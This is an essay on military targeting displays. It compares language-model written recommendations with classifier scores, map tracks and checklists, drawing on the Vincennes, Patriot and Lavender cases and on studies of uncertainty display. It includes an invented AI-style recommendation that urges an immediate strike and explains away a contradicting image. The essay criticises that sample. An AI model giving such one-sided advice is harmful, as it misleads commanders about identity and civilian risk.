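# Written recommendations compared with scores, map tracks and checklists in military targeting displays

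## What a targeting display shows and what the reader must judge

A targeting display is the screen that shows military staff a possible target, the information about it and any recommendation. Until recently such screens held mostly map symbols, numerical scores and checklists. Since 2023 software vendors have added chat interfaces built on language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. These interfaces produce written recommendations, which propose an action or an assessment and give reasons for it.

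Supporters of written recommendations claim that commanders understand a situation better when they read about it in sentences. Researchers can test that claim, and they have tested similar ones in fields such as radiology and intelligence analysis. But a fair test has to start from what the person at the screen is supposed to judge, which includes much more than whether the software chose the right label.

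### From detection to decision

A possible target enters the process when a sensor detects something. On the US military's Maven Smart System, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite imagery and put a yellow box around whatever they label as a potential target, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank. In the next step, identification, an analyst must confirm or reject the label by comparing the object in the box with whatever else is available, such as other images, radar, intercepted signals or documents.

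Legal and policy staff next review whether a strike would be lawful, how many civilians it would probably harm, and whether it would be wise. In British targeting doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, the legal adviser answers whether forces could strike within international law, and the policy adviser answers whether they should. Someone then decides whether to strike. On the American system, the operator can compare the strike assets in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen, and watch its effects through the sensor feeds.

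Errors made at the first step are hard to notice at the last. If the detector misses a vehicle, no box appears around it, so nobody reviews it. The commander also sees objects in the order the software ranks them. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees.

### Four judgments

The reader must judge whether the object is labelled correctly. A missile launcher and a heavy lorry with a covered load can look alike from above, and a signals report helps identify the vehicle only if the signal came from it.

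Second, the reader must judge how old the information is, because every item on the screen describes some moment in the past. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts that early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Outdated data may have been accurate when it was recorded, so checking the record for internal errors does not help. The reader needs the date and some idea of how quickly that kind of fact becomes outdated, which may take years for a building but takes minutes for a vehicle.

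Expected civilian harm depends on where and when the strike lands. Staff estimate who will be near the aim point at that time, and the law of war requires them to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. An estimate for the place where a truck stood an hour ago is of little use if the truck has since moved.

Finally, the reader must judge whether to wait. Another look is worthwhile only if it could change the decision, and waiting risks letting the target disappear or attack. Sometimes more information would not settle the matter. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander whom intelligence has positively identified, in a compound where the estimated harm from a strike is within the permitted limits. He is also in secret talks that might lead to a ceasefire, and he is about to move. A better image of the compound would not help anyone choose between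 striking and letting him go.

### What US policy asks of human judgment

The central American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to ensure that a commander or operator can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy section does not define the appropriate level, but it does require an interface that is readily understandable to trained operators, gives transparent feedback on the system's status, and provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets.

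As far as the public record shows, the directive still stands. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no replacement was public by early December.

An unpublished revision remains possible, because the Pentagon did not announce a related change in April 2026, when it approved new joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to strike. According to the Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and envisages later systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but a person in the loop can press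 "approve" every time and exercise hardly any judgment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it seems to exclude software that only advises a person, even when it covers the weapon that carries out the advice. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition.

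Only softer rules apply to advisory software. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, asked officials on ten military AI projects how closely they followed it. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The review's director pointed out that the memo does not have the standing of a department instruction.

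Congress may add a firmer requirement. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", though according to NOTUS it does not specify what that judgment would involve. The bill is not law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), by 17 November 2026 the House had passed its own version and the Senate had not taken up either bill.

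### One truck, shown two ways

The following case is invented. A detector has flagged a truck, and a report describes it as a mobile missile launcher. Here is the information as a row of fields:

| Object | Reported as | Detector score | Last seen | Supporting reports | Contradicting reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Mobile launcher | 0.91 | 47 min ago | 1 (signals) | 1 (image) |

And here is the same information as a written recommendation, also invented:

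> This truck is very likely a mobile launcher, and the commander should approve a strike now. The detector recognised it with high confidence (0.91), and a signals report from the same area independently supports the identification. Launchers rarely stay in one place for long, and sensors last detected this one 47 minutes ago, so time to act is running out. One image appears inconsistent with a launcher, but camouflage or a poor viewing angle could explain the difference, and it does not outweigh the other evidence. Waiting for more imagery risks losing the target.

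Every value in the row also appears in the paragraph. In the row, the contradicting image has its own cell, as large as the one for the signals report, so a reader can see in a second or two that there is one report on each side. The age of the sighting is just as easy to see. But the row doesn't explain how these items relate. It leaves out what the image shows, whether it was taken before or after the last sighting, and whether the signal came from this truck or from somewhere within ten kilometres of it. A reader in a hurry may also focus on 0.91 because it looks more precise than anything else on the screen.

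The paragraph states the proposed action clearly and includes some reasoning about time, which the row leaves entirely to the reader. But it mentions the contradicting image late and immediately explains it away as the result of camouflage or a bad angle, which nothing in the row supports. It also adds "independently", "very likely" and "high confidence"; the last two are someone's interpretation of 0.91. Its treatment of the 47 minutes is worse. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 31 kilometres in that time, so the figure is first of all a reason to doubt that anyone knows where the truck is, but the paragraph presents it as a reason to hurry.

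Neither the row nor the paragraph mentions civilians. A designer can fix the row by adding a column for them, and the cell will be visibly empty if no estimate exists. A paragraph that omits civilians reads as smoothly as one that covers them.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to prose. An equally fluent paragraph could open with the contradicting image and advise the commander to wait, and a badly designed row could hide the image behind a click. The case shows what each format makes easy, but not how often real staff would make mistakes with either.

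### The basic terms

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and results. If the detector is calibrated, about 91 of every 100 objects that it labels as launchers with a score of 0.91 are launchers. Until someone has checked this, 0.91 is only a classification score, a number that a classifier attaches to a label, and the reader has no basis for treating it as a 91% chance.

*Discrimination* is the reader's ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, which differs from the overall rate of acceptance. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and two officers approve 80 each. The first approves exactly the correct ones. The second approves 64 correct and 16 incorrect, which is what picking at random would give on average. A log that records only how often officers approve would show the same 80% rate for both.

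*Overreliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, as when an officer approves the strike and the truck turns out to be a crane lorry. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. For example, an officer studies the contradicting image, sees no launcher in it, and still goes with the detector. The two often occur together, but if the truck did turn out to be a launcher, the second officer showed automation bias without overreliance. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language account of the reporting on the new targeting doctrine, the document cautions forces against depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

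*Situation awareness* means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an officer with situation awareness knows that a truck was on the road 47 minutes ago, understands the threat it would pose if it were a launcher, and expects it to be somewhere else by now.

### Liked, understood, or better decided

Arguments about display formats tend to conflate three questions: whether staff like the format, whether they understand the information it shows, and whether they make better decisions with it.

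Preference, comprehension and decision quality each need a different kind of evidence. To measure preference, a researcher asks people to rate the display. To measure comprehension, the researcher covers the screen and asks how old the last sighting was and whether any report disagreed with the label. Decision quality takes the most work to measure. The researcher needs a set of cases whose true answers are known, including some in which the software's advice is wrong, and then counts how often people correctly approve and correctly refuse.

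Good results on one question do not guarantee good results on the next. An officer could enjoy reading the truck paragraph, correctly remember the 47 minutes and the contradicting image, and still approve the strike because the camouflage explanation sounded sensible. Another officer could dislike the row, say so in the questionnaire, and hold off because one report contradicted the other.

The CSIS explainer on Maven concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its figures cover speed, staff size, and the number of users and targets, but not wrong approvals, so they don't show whether judgment quality was maintained.

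Directive 3000.09 has a milder version of the same gap. The stated purpose of its interface clause is informed and appropriate decisions, but the clause requires a screen that trained operators readily understand. The directive separately requires realistic operational testing, which testers could use to score decisions, but the interface clause alone does not require them to.

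## Tracks, classification scores and checklists

Every entry in the invented truck's row results from several processing steps. Software groups sensor reports into a track, a person or a rule gives the track an identity, a classifier produces the 0.91, and a checklist governs what the staff may do next. Each step discards information. Most of this loss is intended, since nobody could run a targeting cell from raw radar returns, but some of the lost information is about how uncertain the results are.

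### How sensor reports become a track

A *track* is a system's running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity, which software builds from repeated sensor reports. Suppose a radar detects something at 10:00:00 and again ten seconds later. If the two positions imply a plausible speed, the software links them, calculates a course, and predicts where the object should be at 10:00:20. When the next report arrives near that point, the software adds it to the track and corrects the estimate. The more precise the sensor, the more weight the software gives the new report relative to its prediction. If no report arrives, many systems keep moving the track along its old course for a while, so the symbol continues across the map without new sensor data.

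Most problems with tracks come from attaching reports to the wrong one. Two aircraft that pass close together can have their tracks swapped, and two sensors observing one aircraft can produce two tracks for it. Other evidence must also be matched to the right track. For example, identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio challenge and reads the coded reply from an aircraft's transponder, but the reply still has to be matched to the aircraft that sent it.

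Combining sensor data automatically was still a research problem in the 2000s. *Final Report on Human Factors Research Conducted under the COMDAT Technology Demonstrator* (Matthews, Rehak and McFadden, 2007) summarises nearly seven years of related Canadian work for the navy's Halifax-class frigates, including work on what role the operator should play.

### Symbols on the map and numbers beside it

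A track appears on the map as a symbol whose shape and colour show its identity. In the current US and NATO symbol set, a hostile track is a red diamond and an unknown track is a yellow cloverleaf. On naval displays, a line called the speed leader points in the direction the track is heading and is longer for faster tracks.

Hines (1998), in *Decision Aids in Airborne Command and Control Platforms*, drew on his own service in the E-2C, a carrier-based radar aircraft, to describe the strengths and weaknesses of this picture. In his example, a friendly, an unknown and a hostile aircraft converge on one point. An operator can see at a glance from the speed leaders that all three will arrive at about the same time. But the map is flat, so he cannot see whether they will arrive at the same height. To find out, he selects the friendly aircraft, reads its altitude as a number elsewhere on the screen,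 memorises it, then selects the unknown aircraft and compares the two. Meanwhile, the hostile aircraft may have manoeuvred. Hines was arguing for three-dimensional displays, so he had a reason to dwell on this weakness, but the memory burden is real whether or not such displays would solve it.

The identity label condenses even more information. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) estimate in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that a naval officer with full data would use about twelve variables to identify a contact and infer its intent, and that two or three are rarely enough. Altitude alone, for example, is little help between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, where many aircraft fly. Officers generally do not treat an aircraft above that range as a threat, and they worry more about one below it.

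One symbol replaces all twelve variables. Labels such as "suspect" and "assumed friend" show some of the doubt, but only at one coarse level. Designers can also draw an uncertain position as an ellipse or blur a symbol to show doubt, but the ordinary red diamond looks the same whether the identification is certain or a guess.

### Why a score is not a probability

On drone and satellite imagery, detection boxes mark objects as symbols do on a map. A typical detector proposes rectangles in the image, gives each one a score for every available label, and draws a box where the best score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more launchers but also wrongly marks more harmless lorries. Many classifiers also force the scores across all labels to add up to 1, so a crane lorry with no label of its own is scored as something else. Older systems may instead calculate a score from a set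 of rules, adding points for high speed, low altitude or a missing IFF reply.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. It is tempting to conclude that a box is 95% likely to contain a launcher. Whether that is right depends on how common launchers are, which statisticians call the base rate. Let it be 2%, and take 1,000 objects:

- 20 are launchers, and the detector boxes 19 of them.
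- 980 are something else, and the detector boxes 49 of them.
- Of the 68 boxes, 19 contain launchers, which is about 28%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. With $L$ for "the object is a launcher" and $D$ for "the detector boxes it":

$$P(L \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(D \mid L)\,P(L) + P(D \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

$$= \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.019}{0.068} \approx 0.28$$

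So this detector is wrong more than seven times in ten when it draws a box, without any fault in its test results. It is still useful, because a box raises the chance of a launcher from 2% to 28%, and the absence of a box lowers it to about 0.1%. The same detector gives very different answers in different places:

| Share of objects that are launchers | Chance that a boxed object is a launcher |
|---|---|
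| 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

The truck's 0.91 has the same problem. Suppose engineers checked the scores on a test set in which half the objects were launchers, and found that 91% of objects scoring 0.91 were launchers. The detector is then used on a road where launchers make up 2% of traffic. If launchers and lorries each look the same there as they did in the test set, an object scoring 0.91 has about a 17% chance of being a launcher. Engineers can correct scores for this, but they need to know the new base rate, and the screen normally doesn't indicate which base rate they assumed.

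A detection by a second sensor with the same error rates would raise the 28% to about 88% if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. If the same tarpaulin caused false detections in both sensors, the second detection would add almost nothing, though the screen would show both as support.

Setting the base rate requires a judgment about whether to compare with all vehicles in the country or only with large vehicles near a known launch site last night. A commander who chooses the second group may reasonably arrive at a probability far above 28%.

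### Checklists and permission to strike

The checklist concerns what the staff may do about the object. Before a planned strike, American staff work through a collateral-damage procedure that asks roughly these questions:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, angle or time of day reduce the harm?
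4. If not, how many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the expected military gain, and does the decision need a more senior commander?

On the checklist, a blank beside question 4 is as easy to see as an empty cell in the truck's row. But the first answer repeats any error in the identity label, and a "yes" looks the same whether the analyst was nearly certain or barely persuaded. The casualty estimate can also hide uncertainty. In an invented case, a local commander may approve strikes with up to five expected civilian deaths. Staff estimate four, although the evidence would support anything from none to fifteen. The strike passes, and the form records the estimate of four without the range.

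### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its own data, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the console data with the crew's reports.

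The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds, but the listening window of his IFF readout stayed over the airfield instead of following the aircraft. The code he received, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. He reported a possible F-14, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. Throughout, the main computer held only the airliner's own code for the track.

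Tags on that screen could run to 24 characters, enough for "POSSIBLE F-14, 1 REPLY". The crew still expressed doubt outside the display for a while. Within one minute, they warned an "Iranian fighter" on the military distress frequency and told the pilot on the civilian frequency, "Your identity is not known". An officer jumped up to say that this might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

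The other problem was that the four large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not display altitude in real time. Individual consoles showed the current altitude as a number, so operators had to remember earlier readings to see the trend. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, a range that Hutchins and colleagues describe as hard to interpret, where the direction of change can be more informative than the height. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, through 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles from the ship, 10,000 at 20 and 12,000 at 14, until a missile hit it at 13,500.

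But once the aircraft was within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began reporting over the voice circuit that it was descending. Three other members of the watch supported his report, though perhaps not independently. The captain's air-defence adviser passed it on without checking the readout in front of him.

The US Department of Defense investigators never established why several people made the same mistake. They suggested that the coordinator, convinced that he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They also suggested that he swapped the range and altitude figures, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, gives another explanation. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending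 towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending, which was true of the Navy jet but not of the airliner.

The 1988 report rules out a track mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but this does not address the reuse of 4474. The report's timeline shows that an operator briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the missiles struck, when that number belonged to something 110 miles away. Cox's version therefore seems at least compatible with the recorded data, though it would not explain every false memory of a dive. One crewman, for example, recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched that of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck.

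The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats and a jammed gun. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. Senior officers disagreed about how much this report mattered. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, and thought the crew would have acted much the same if the label had stayed at "unidentified assumed hostile". General Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it may have been pivotal. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone.

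Base rates also matter in this case. One reason the captain gave for firing was that the aircraft was coming straight at him. But during the gun battle his ship had moved to within a mile of the centreline of a civil airway, so any airliner on that route would have come almost straight at him. An indicator helps identify an attacker only if attackers show it more often than airliners do. Ten civilian flights were due out of Bandar Abbas that day, and Iranian fighters had rarely attacked shipping since August 1986. However, they had flown during a battle with US forces in April, and the ship had warnings of a possible attack that weekend, so the captain did not necessarily ignore the base rates.

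According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public, incorrectly, that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. After the investigation he recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and the Navy later built a prototype display that went much further.

The accident led to better graphics, but it counts somewhat against replacing numbers with sentences. The numbers on the consoles were correct. The captain heard the error from people he trusted, who had already turned a row of readings into a conclusion.

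### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on two coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributes the incidents partly to the misclassification of aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and as a ballistic missile. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), confirms that the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile.

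The Tornado's label as an anti-radiation missile was definite but rested on weak evidence. According to the ministry's summary, the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The lack of a friendly IFF reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, so a missing reply often meant only that the equipment had failed. The board calls the displays a poor match for the conditions, but its public summary does not describe the displays, so it is unclear whether anything on the screen indicated a doubtful match.

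The Patriot system ran largely automatically, a design that suits heavy missile attacks, and the Army had taught operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

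The war also provides a real base rate. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The batteries also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Even at that low error rate, nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft, if the batteries engaged nothing else. The sortie count is a crude denominator because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several, but even a much lower error rate would have left a crew with good reason to doubt a "missile" label.

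### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to rate people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the report, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. Officers spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, often only to confirm that the person was a man, even though an internal check had found errors in about 10% of cases.

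The Israeli military denies this account and says it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The public evidence does not settle the dispute.

If the reporting is right, the rating of people had the same weaknesses as the truck's 0.91 score. The officers said that the cut-off for counting someone as a militant changed and that commanders pressed for more targets. If the cut-off was lowered, a man rated just below the old one could become a target although nobody had learned anything new about him. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly on the list, and a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a name and a rating would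 be unlikely to spot them.

### What prose should be compared with

Scores and symbols hide uncertainty too, so written recommendations should be compared with the displays staff use now, including scores that nobody has checked against local base rates and labels from which the word "possible" has been dropped. It would be unfair to compare them with a perfect table in which every score is calibrated, every sighting has a date and every contradicting report has its own cell. Few staff have ever worked with such a table. A written recommendation with the words "one brief military reply, possibly from another aircraft" would have given the captain of the *Vincennes* more information than the tag did.

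A poor display is easy to outperform, though, and it can also be improved. Adding a word for the altitude trend, or the false-alarm count beside a box, costs far less than a language model. If an experiment compares prose only with an unimproved display, a buyer cannot use it to decide whether to pay for a language model or a better display.

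## Drawing uncertainty about position and identity on a map

Drawing uncertainty on the map is an obvious way to improve it. This is easy for position, because tracking software already calculates how far off each estimate may be. Uncertainty about identity is harder to draw, and some kinds of uncertainty have no natural location on a map.

### From a covariance matrix to an ellipse

Tracking software stores a position as a best estimate plus a *covariance matrix*, a small grid of numbers that describes the likely error. On a flat map it has four entries:

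$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_x^2 & \sigma_{xy} \\ \sigma_{xy} & \sigma_y^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the east–west error and $\sigma_y$ is that of the north–south error. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how the two errors vary together, and is positive if objects further east than estimated also tend to be further north than estimated.

Take an invented track with these values, in square metres:

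$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 85{,}000 & 75{,}000 \\ 75{,}000 & 85{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard deviation is about 292 m both east-west and north-south, but the covariance is large, so most of the error runs along a line from south-west to north-east. A reader who saw only the two standard deviations would probably imagine a circle. The software finds the line by calculating the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions in which the two errors are independent. The matching eigenvalues are 160,000 and 10,000, and their square roots give a standard deviation of 400 m along the line and 100 m across it.

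If the errors follow a normal distribution, the object has a 95% chance of lying inside the ellipse

$$(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}) \le 5.99$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the estimated position and $\mathbf{x}$ is any point on the map. The left side is the squared distance between them, measured in standard deviations. In two dimensions the chance that this quantity exceeds some value $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$. Setting that to 0.05 gives $c = -2\ln 0.05 \approx 5.99$. The half-axes are therefore $\sqrt{5.99} \times 400 \approx 979$ m and $\sqrt{5.99} \times 100 \approx 245$ m.

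An ellipse must extend more than 1.96 standard deviations from its center to contain the object 95% of the time, because a position estimate on a map can be wrong in two directions at once. The familiar 1.96 figure covers 95% of cases only when errors fall along a single line. An ellipse drawn at that distance would contain the object only about 85% of the time.

A designer can choose other percentages, and the same track then looks quite different:

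| Chance that the object is inside | Constant | Long half-axis | Short half-axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.00 | 400 m | 100 m |
| 50% | 1.39 | 471 m | 118 m |
| 95% | 5.99 | 979 m | 245 m |
| 99% | 9.21 | 1,214 m | 303 m |

A reader cannot tell a precise track with a 99% ellipse from a less precise track with a 50% ellipse unless the screen states the percentage.

The ellipse should also grow when no new report arrives, because a small error in speed becomes a large error in position. If the speed error is independent of the position error, then after $t$ seconds the standard deviation along each axis is

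$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_v^2\,t^2}$$

Suppose the software estimates the object's speed along each axis with a standard deviation of 2 metres a second, about 7 kilometres an hour. After one minute the half-axes of the 95% ellipse are 1,022 m and 382 m. After five minutes they are 1,765 m and 1,489 m. After 47 minutes, the age of the truck's last sighting, both are about 13.8 km, and the area has grown from 0.75 to about 600 square kilometres. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the driver neither turned nor stopped. Trackers usually add an allowance for such manoeuvres, which makes the ellipse grow faster.

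The invented paragraph about the truck presented the 47 minutes as a reason to hurry. A reader would be unlikely to make that mistake with a map that showed the same 47 minutes as an uncertainty circle 28 kilometres wide.

However, the ellipse covers only the errors that the software models. A truck mostly stays on roads, so its possible positions after 47 minutes lie mostly along the road network rather than filling an ellipse. The calculation also assumes that every report belonged to this track. If some were of another truck, the ellipse may be small and in the wrong place.

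### Submarine officers with words, tables and pictures

Submarines are a good test of such displays because their crews work with extreme uncertainty about other vessels' positions. They rely mostly on passive sonar, which gives the direction of a noise but not its distance. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013) explain in *Visualizing Uncertainty* that the crew has to work out three unknowns (course, speed and range) from two known quantities (bearing and time). A slow vessel nearby and a fast one far away can produce the same bearings. Crews narrow down the range by manoeuvring their own boat and listening again.

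*Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making* (Kirschenbaum and Arruda, 1994) comes closest to a direct comparison of words and pictures. Sixteen experienced submarine officers acted as commanders in eight simulated scenarios that presented uncertainty either verbally or as a graphic. The experimenters also varied how noisy the ocean was and how well the available information modelled it. The graphic led to better range estimates only when the noise was high and the model of the environment was right. The officers' confidence did not reliably differ between the two formats.

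Both conditions make sense. With little noise there is not much uncertainty to show, and with a bad model of the ocean the ellipse itself is probably wrong. But later accounts tend to omit these conditions. The 2013 paper, for example, says only that the ellipse significantly improved accuracy. The confidence result also shows that asking the officers how sure they felt would not have revealed that the graphic helped. The text in this experiment only described uncertainty about a position and did not recommend an action, so the result provides little evidence about written recommendations as a whole.

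Kirschenbaum and colleagues followed this up by comparing pictures with tables. Fifteen lieutenants who taught at the US Submarine School finished the study. Seven taught tactics or similar skills and counted as experts, and eight taught other subjects, such as navigation. Each officer hunted a single contact twice, once with a table of possible solutions and once with the uncertainty drawn spatially, and announced when he knew enough to fire a torpedo.

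The chance of a hit was 0.80 with the spatial display and 0.62 with the table. Experts did equally well with both, so the gain came from the non-experts, who reached 0.75 with the spatial display, compared with 0.84 for experts overall. The officers took an average of 582 seconds with the spatial display and 695 with the table, but individual times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Of the remarks they made aloud, 27% with the spatial display and 31% with the table involved mental work beyond reading the screen.

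This is decent evidence that a picture helps less practised officers with a spatial problem, but the numbers need some caution. The paper reports 37 results (27 hits and 10 misses), although 15 officers with two scenarios each should have produced 30. It also reports a p-value below 0.02 for the overall difference between experts and non-experts, but the statistic it gives corresponds to about 0.05. The spatial display graded all possible solutions while the table listed only the most likely ones, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra information.

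The authors explain this by arguing that a display should show uncertainty in the same form as the problem, in space if the question is where something is and over time if the question is when it will arrive. They cite an earlier experiment on predicting when a ship would reach a pier, in which an animation helped under the hardest conditions but spatial and numerical displays did not. If they are right, the success of ellipses for position doesn't mean that graphics will help with every judgment at a targeting display.

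Results with less experienced people have been weaker. Brolese (2005), in *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments*, gave 24 university students a similar task with a 50%, 75%, 95% or 99% ellipse, a bare dot, or a table with no picture. The format made little difference on most measures. When students had to state a minimum and maximum range that contained the enemy submarine, they did best with the 95% and 99% ellipses, after accounting for how wide they set the limits. This may be only because they read the limits off the edge of the ellipse. Someone who does this with a 50% ellipse will often be wrong, even if they understand the task well.

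### Why identity is harder to draw

Unlike an error in position, an error in identity has no size or direction. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives the truck a 60% chance of being a launcher, 30% of being a covered lorry and 10% of being a crane lorry. The symbol can't show an average of the three vehicles, and the two lorries can't be ranked by how far they are from a launcher, so the designer has to fit a list of probabilities into a symbol a few millimetres wide.

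| Method | What the truck would look like | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or faded icon | A launcher symbol, partly transparent | What else it might be |
| Blended icon | A mixture of launcher and lorry | How much of each, and the crane lorry |
| Colour | A paler or different shade | What else it might be; colour already marks friend or enemy |
| Added number | A launcher symbol with "60%" | How the other 40% divides |
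| Ranked alternatives | Launcher 60%, lorry 30%, crane lorry 10% | Space on the map for other symbols |

Two objects can have the same top probability but call for different decisions, depending on what else they might be. If an object is 60% likely to be the target and the alternative is an empty decoy, a mistaken strike wastes a missile, but if the alternative is a bus, the strike may kill everyone on board.

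Andre and Cutler (1998), in *Displaying Uncertainty in Advanced Navigation Systems*, observed that few human-factors studies had dealt with displaying uncertainty, although new displays were spreading in aircraft, cars and ships. They ran two initial studies to show that displaying uncertainty was useful and to find the best way to draw it.

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested degraded and blended icons. In the first study, participants sorted icons from five sets and were able to rank them by the level of doubt they were designed to express. The second study used three of the sets on a simulated radar screen, where participants identified contacts as hostile or friendly. Some displays showed degraded icons with a numerical probability, some showed ordinary icons with the probability, and some showed degraded icons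 alone. Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better on some measures and equally well on the rest.

A blurred icon can replace a number without harm, at least when there are only two possible identities. Two identities are the easiest to blend because a single scale from friend to enemy covers every possibility. It is unclear how well the method would work with more identities, such as three kinds of lorry.

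Bisantz and others found a smaller effect of format in *Displaying Uncertainty*. They found few differences in performance between ways of presenting uncertainty, but people did better when the information was more specific. Designers should perhaps favor a finer scale over a cleverer icon if they have to choose.

In *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011) had participants play a game in which they protected a city from missiles while birds and planes were also flying. One display showed each object's most likely identity as a solid icon. A second also showed the most likely identity, but varied the icon's transparency to show how uncertain it was. A third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. Some participants could switch among the three, and each version came with or without numbers.

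Participants who could switch performed best, and the numbers made little difference. But when participants could see probabilities in either form, they fired sooner, while objects were further from the city and less likely to be missiles.

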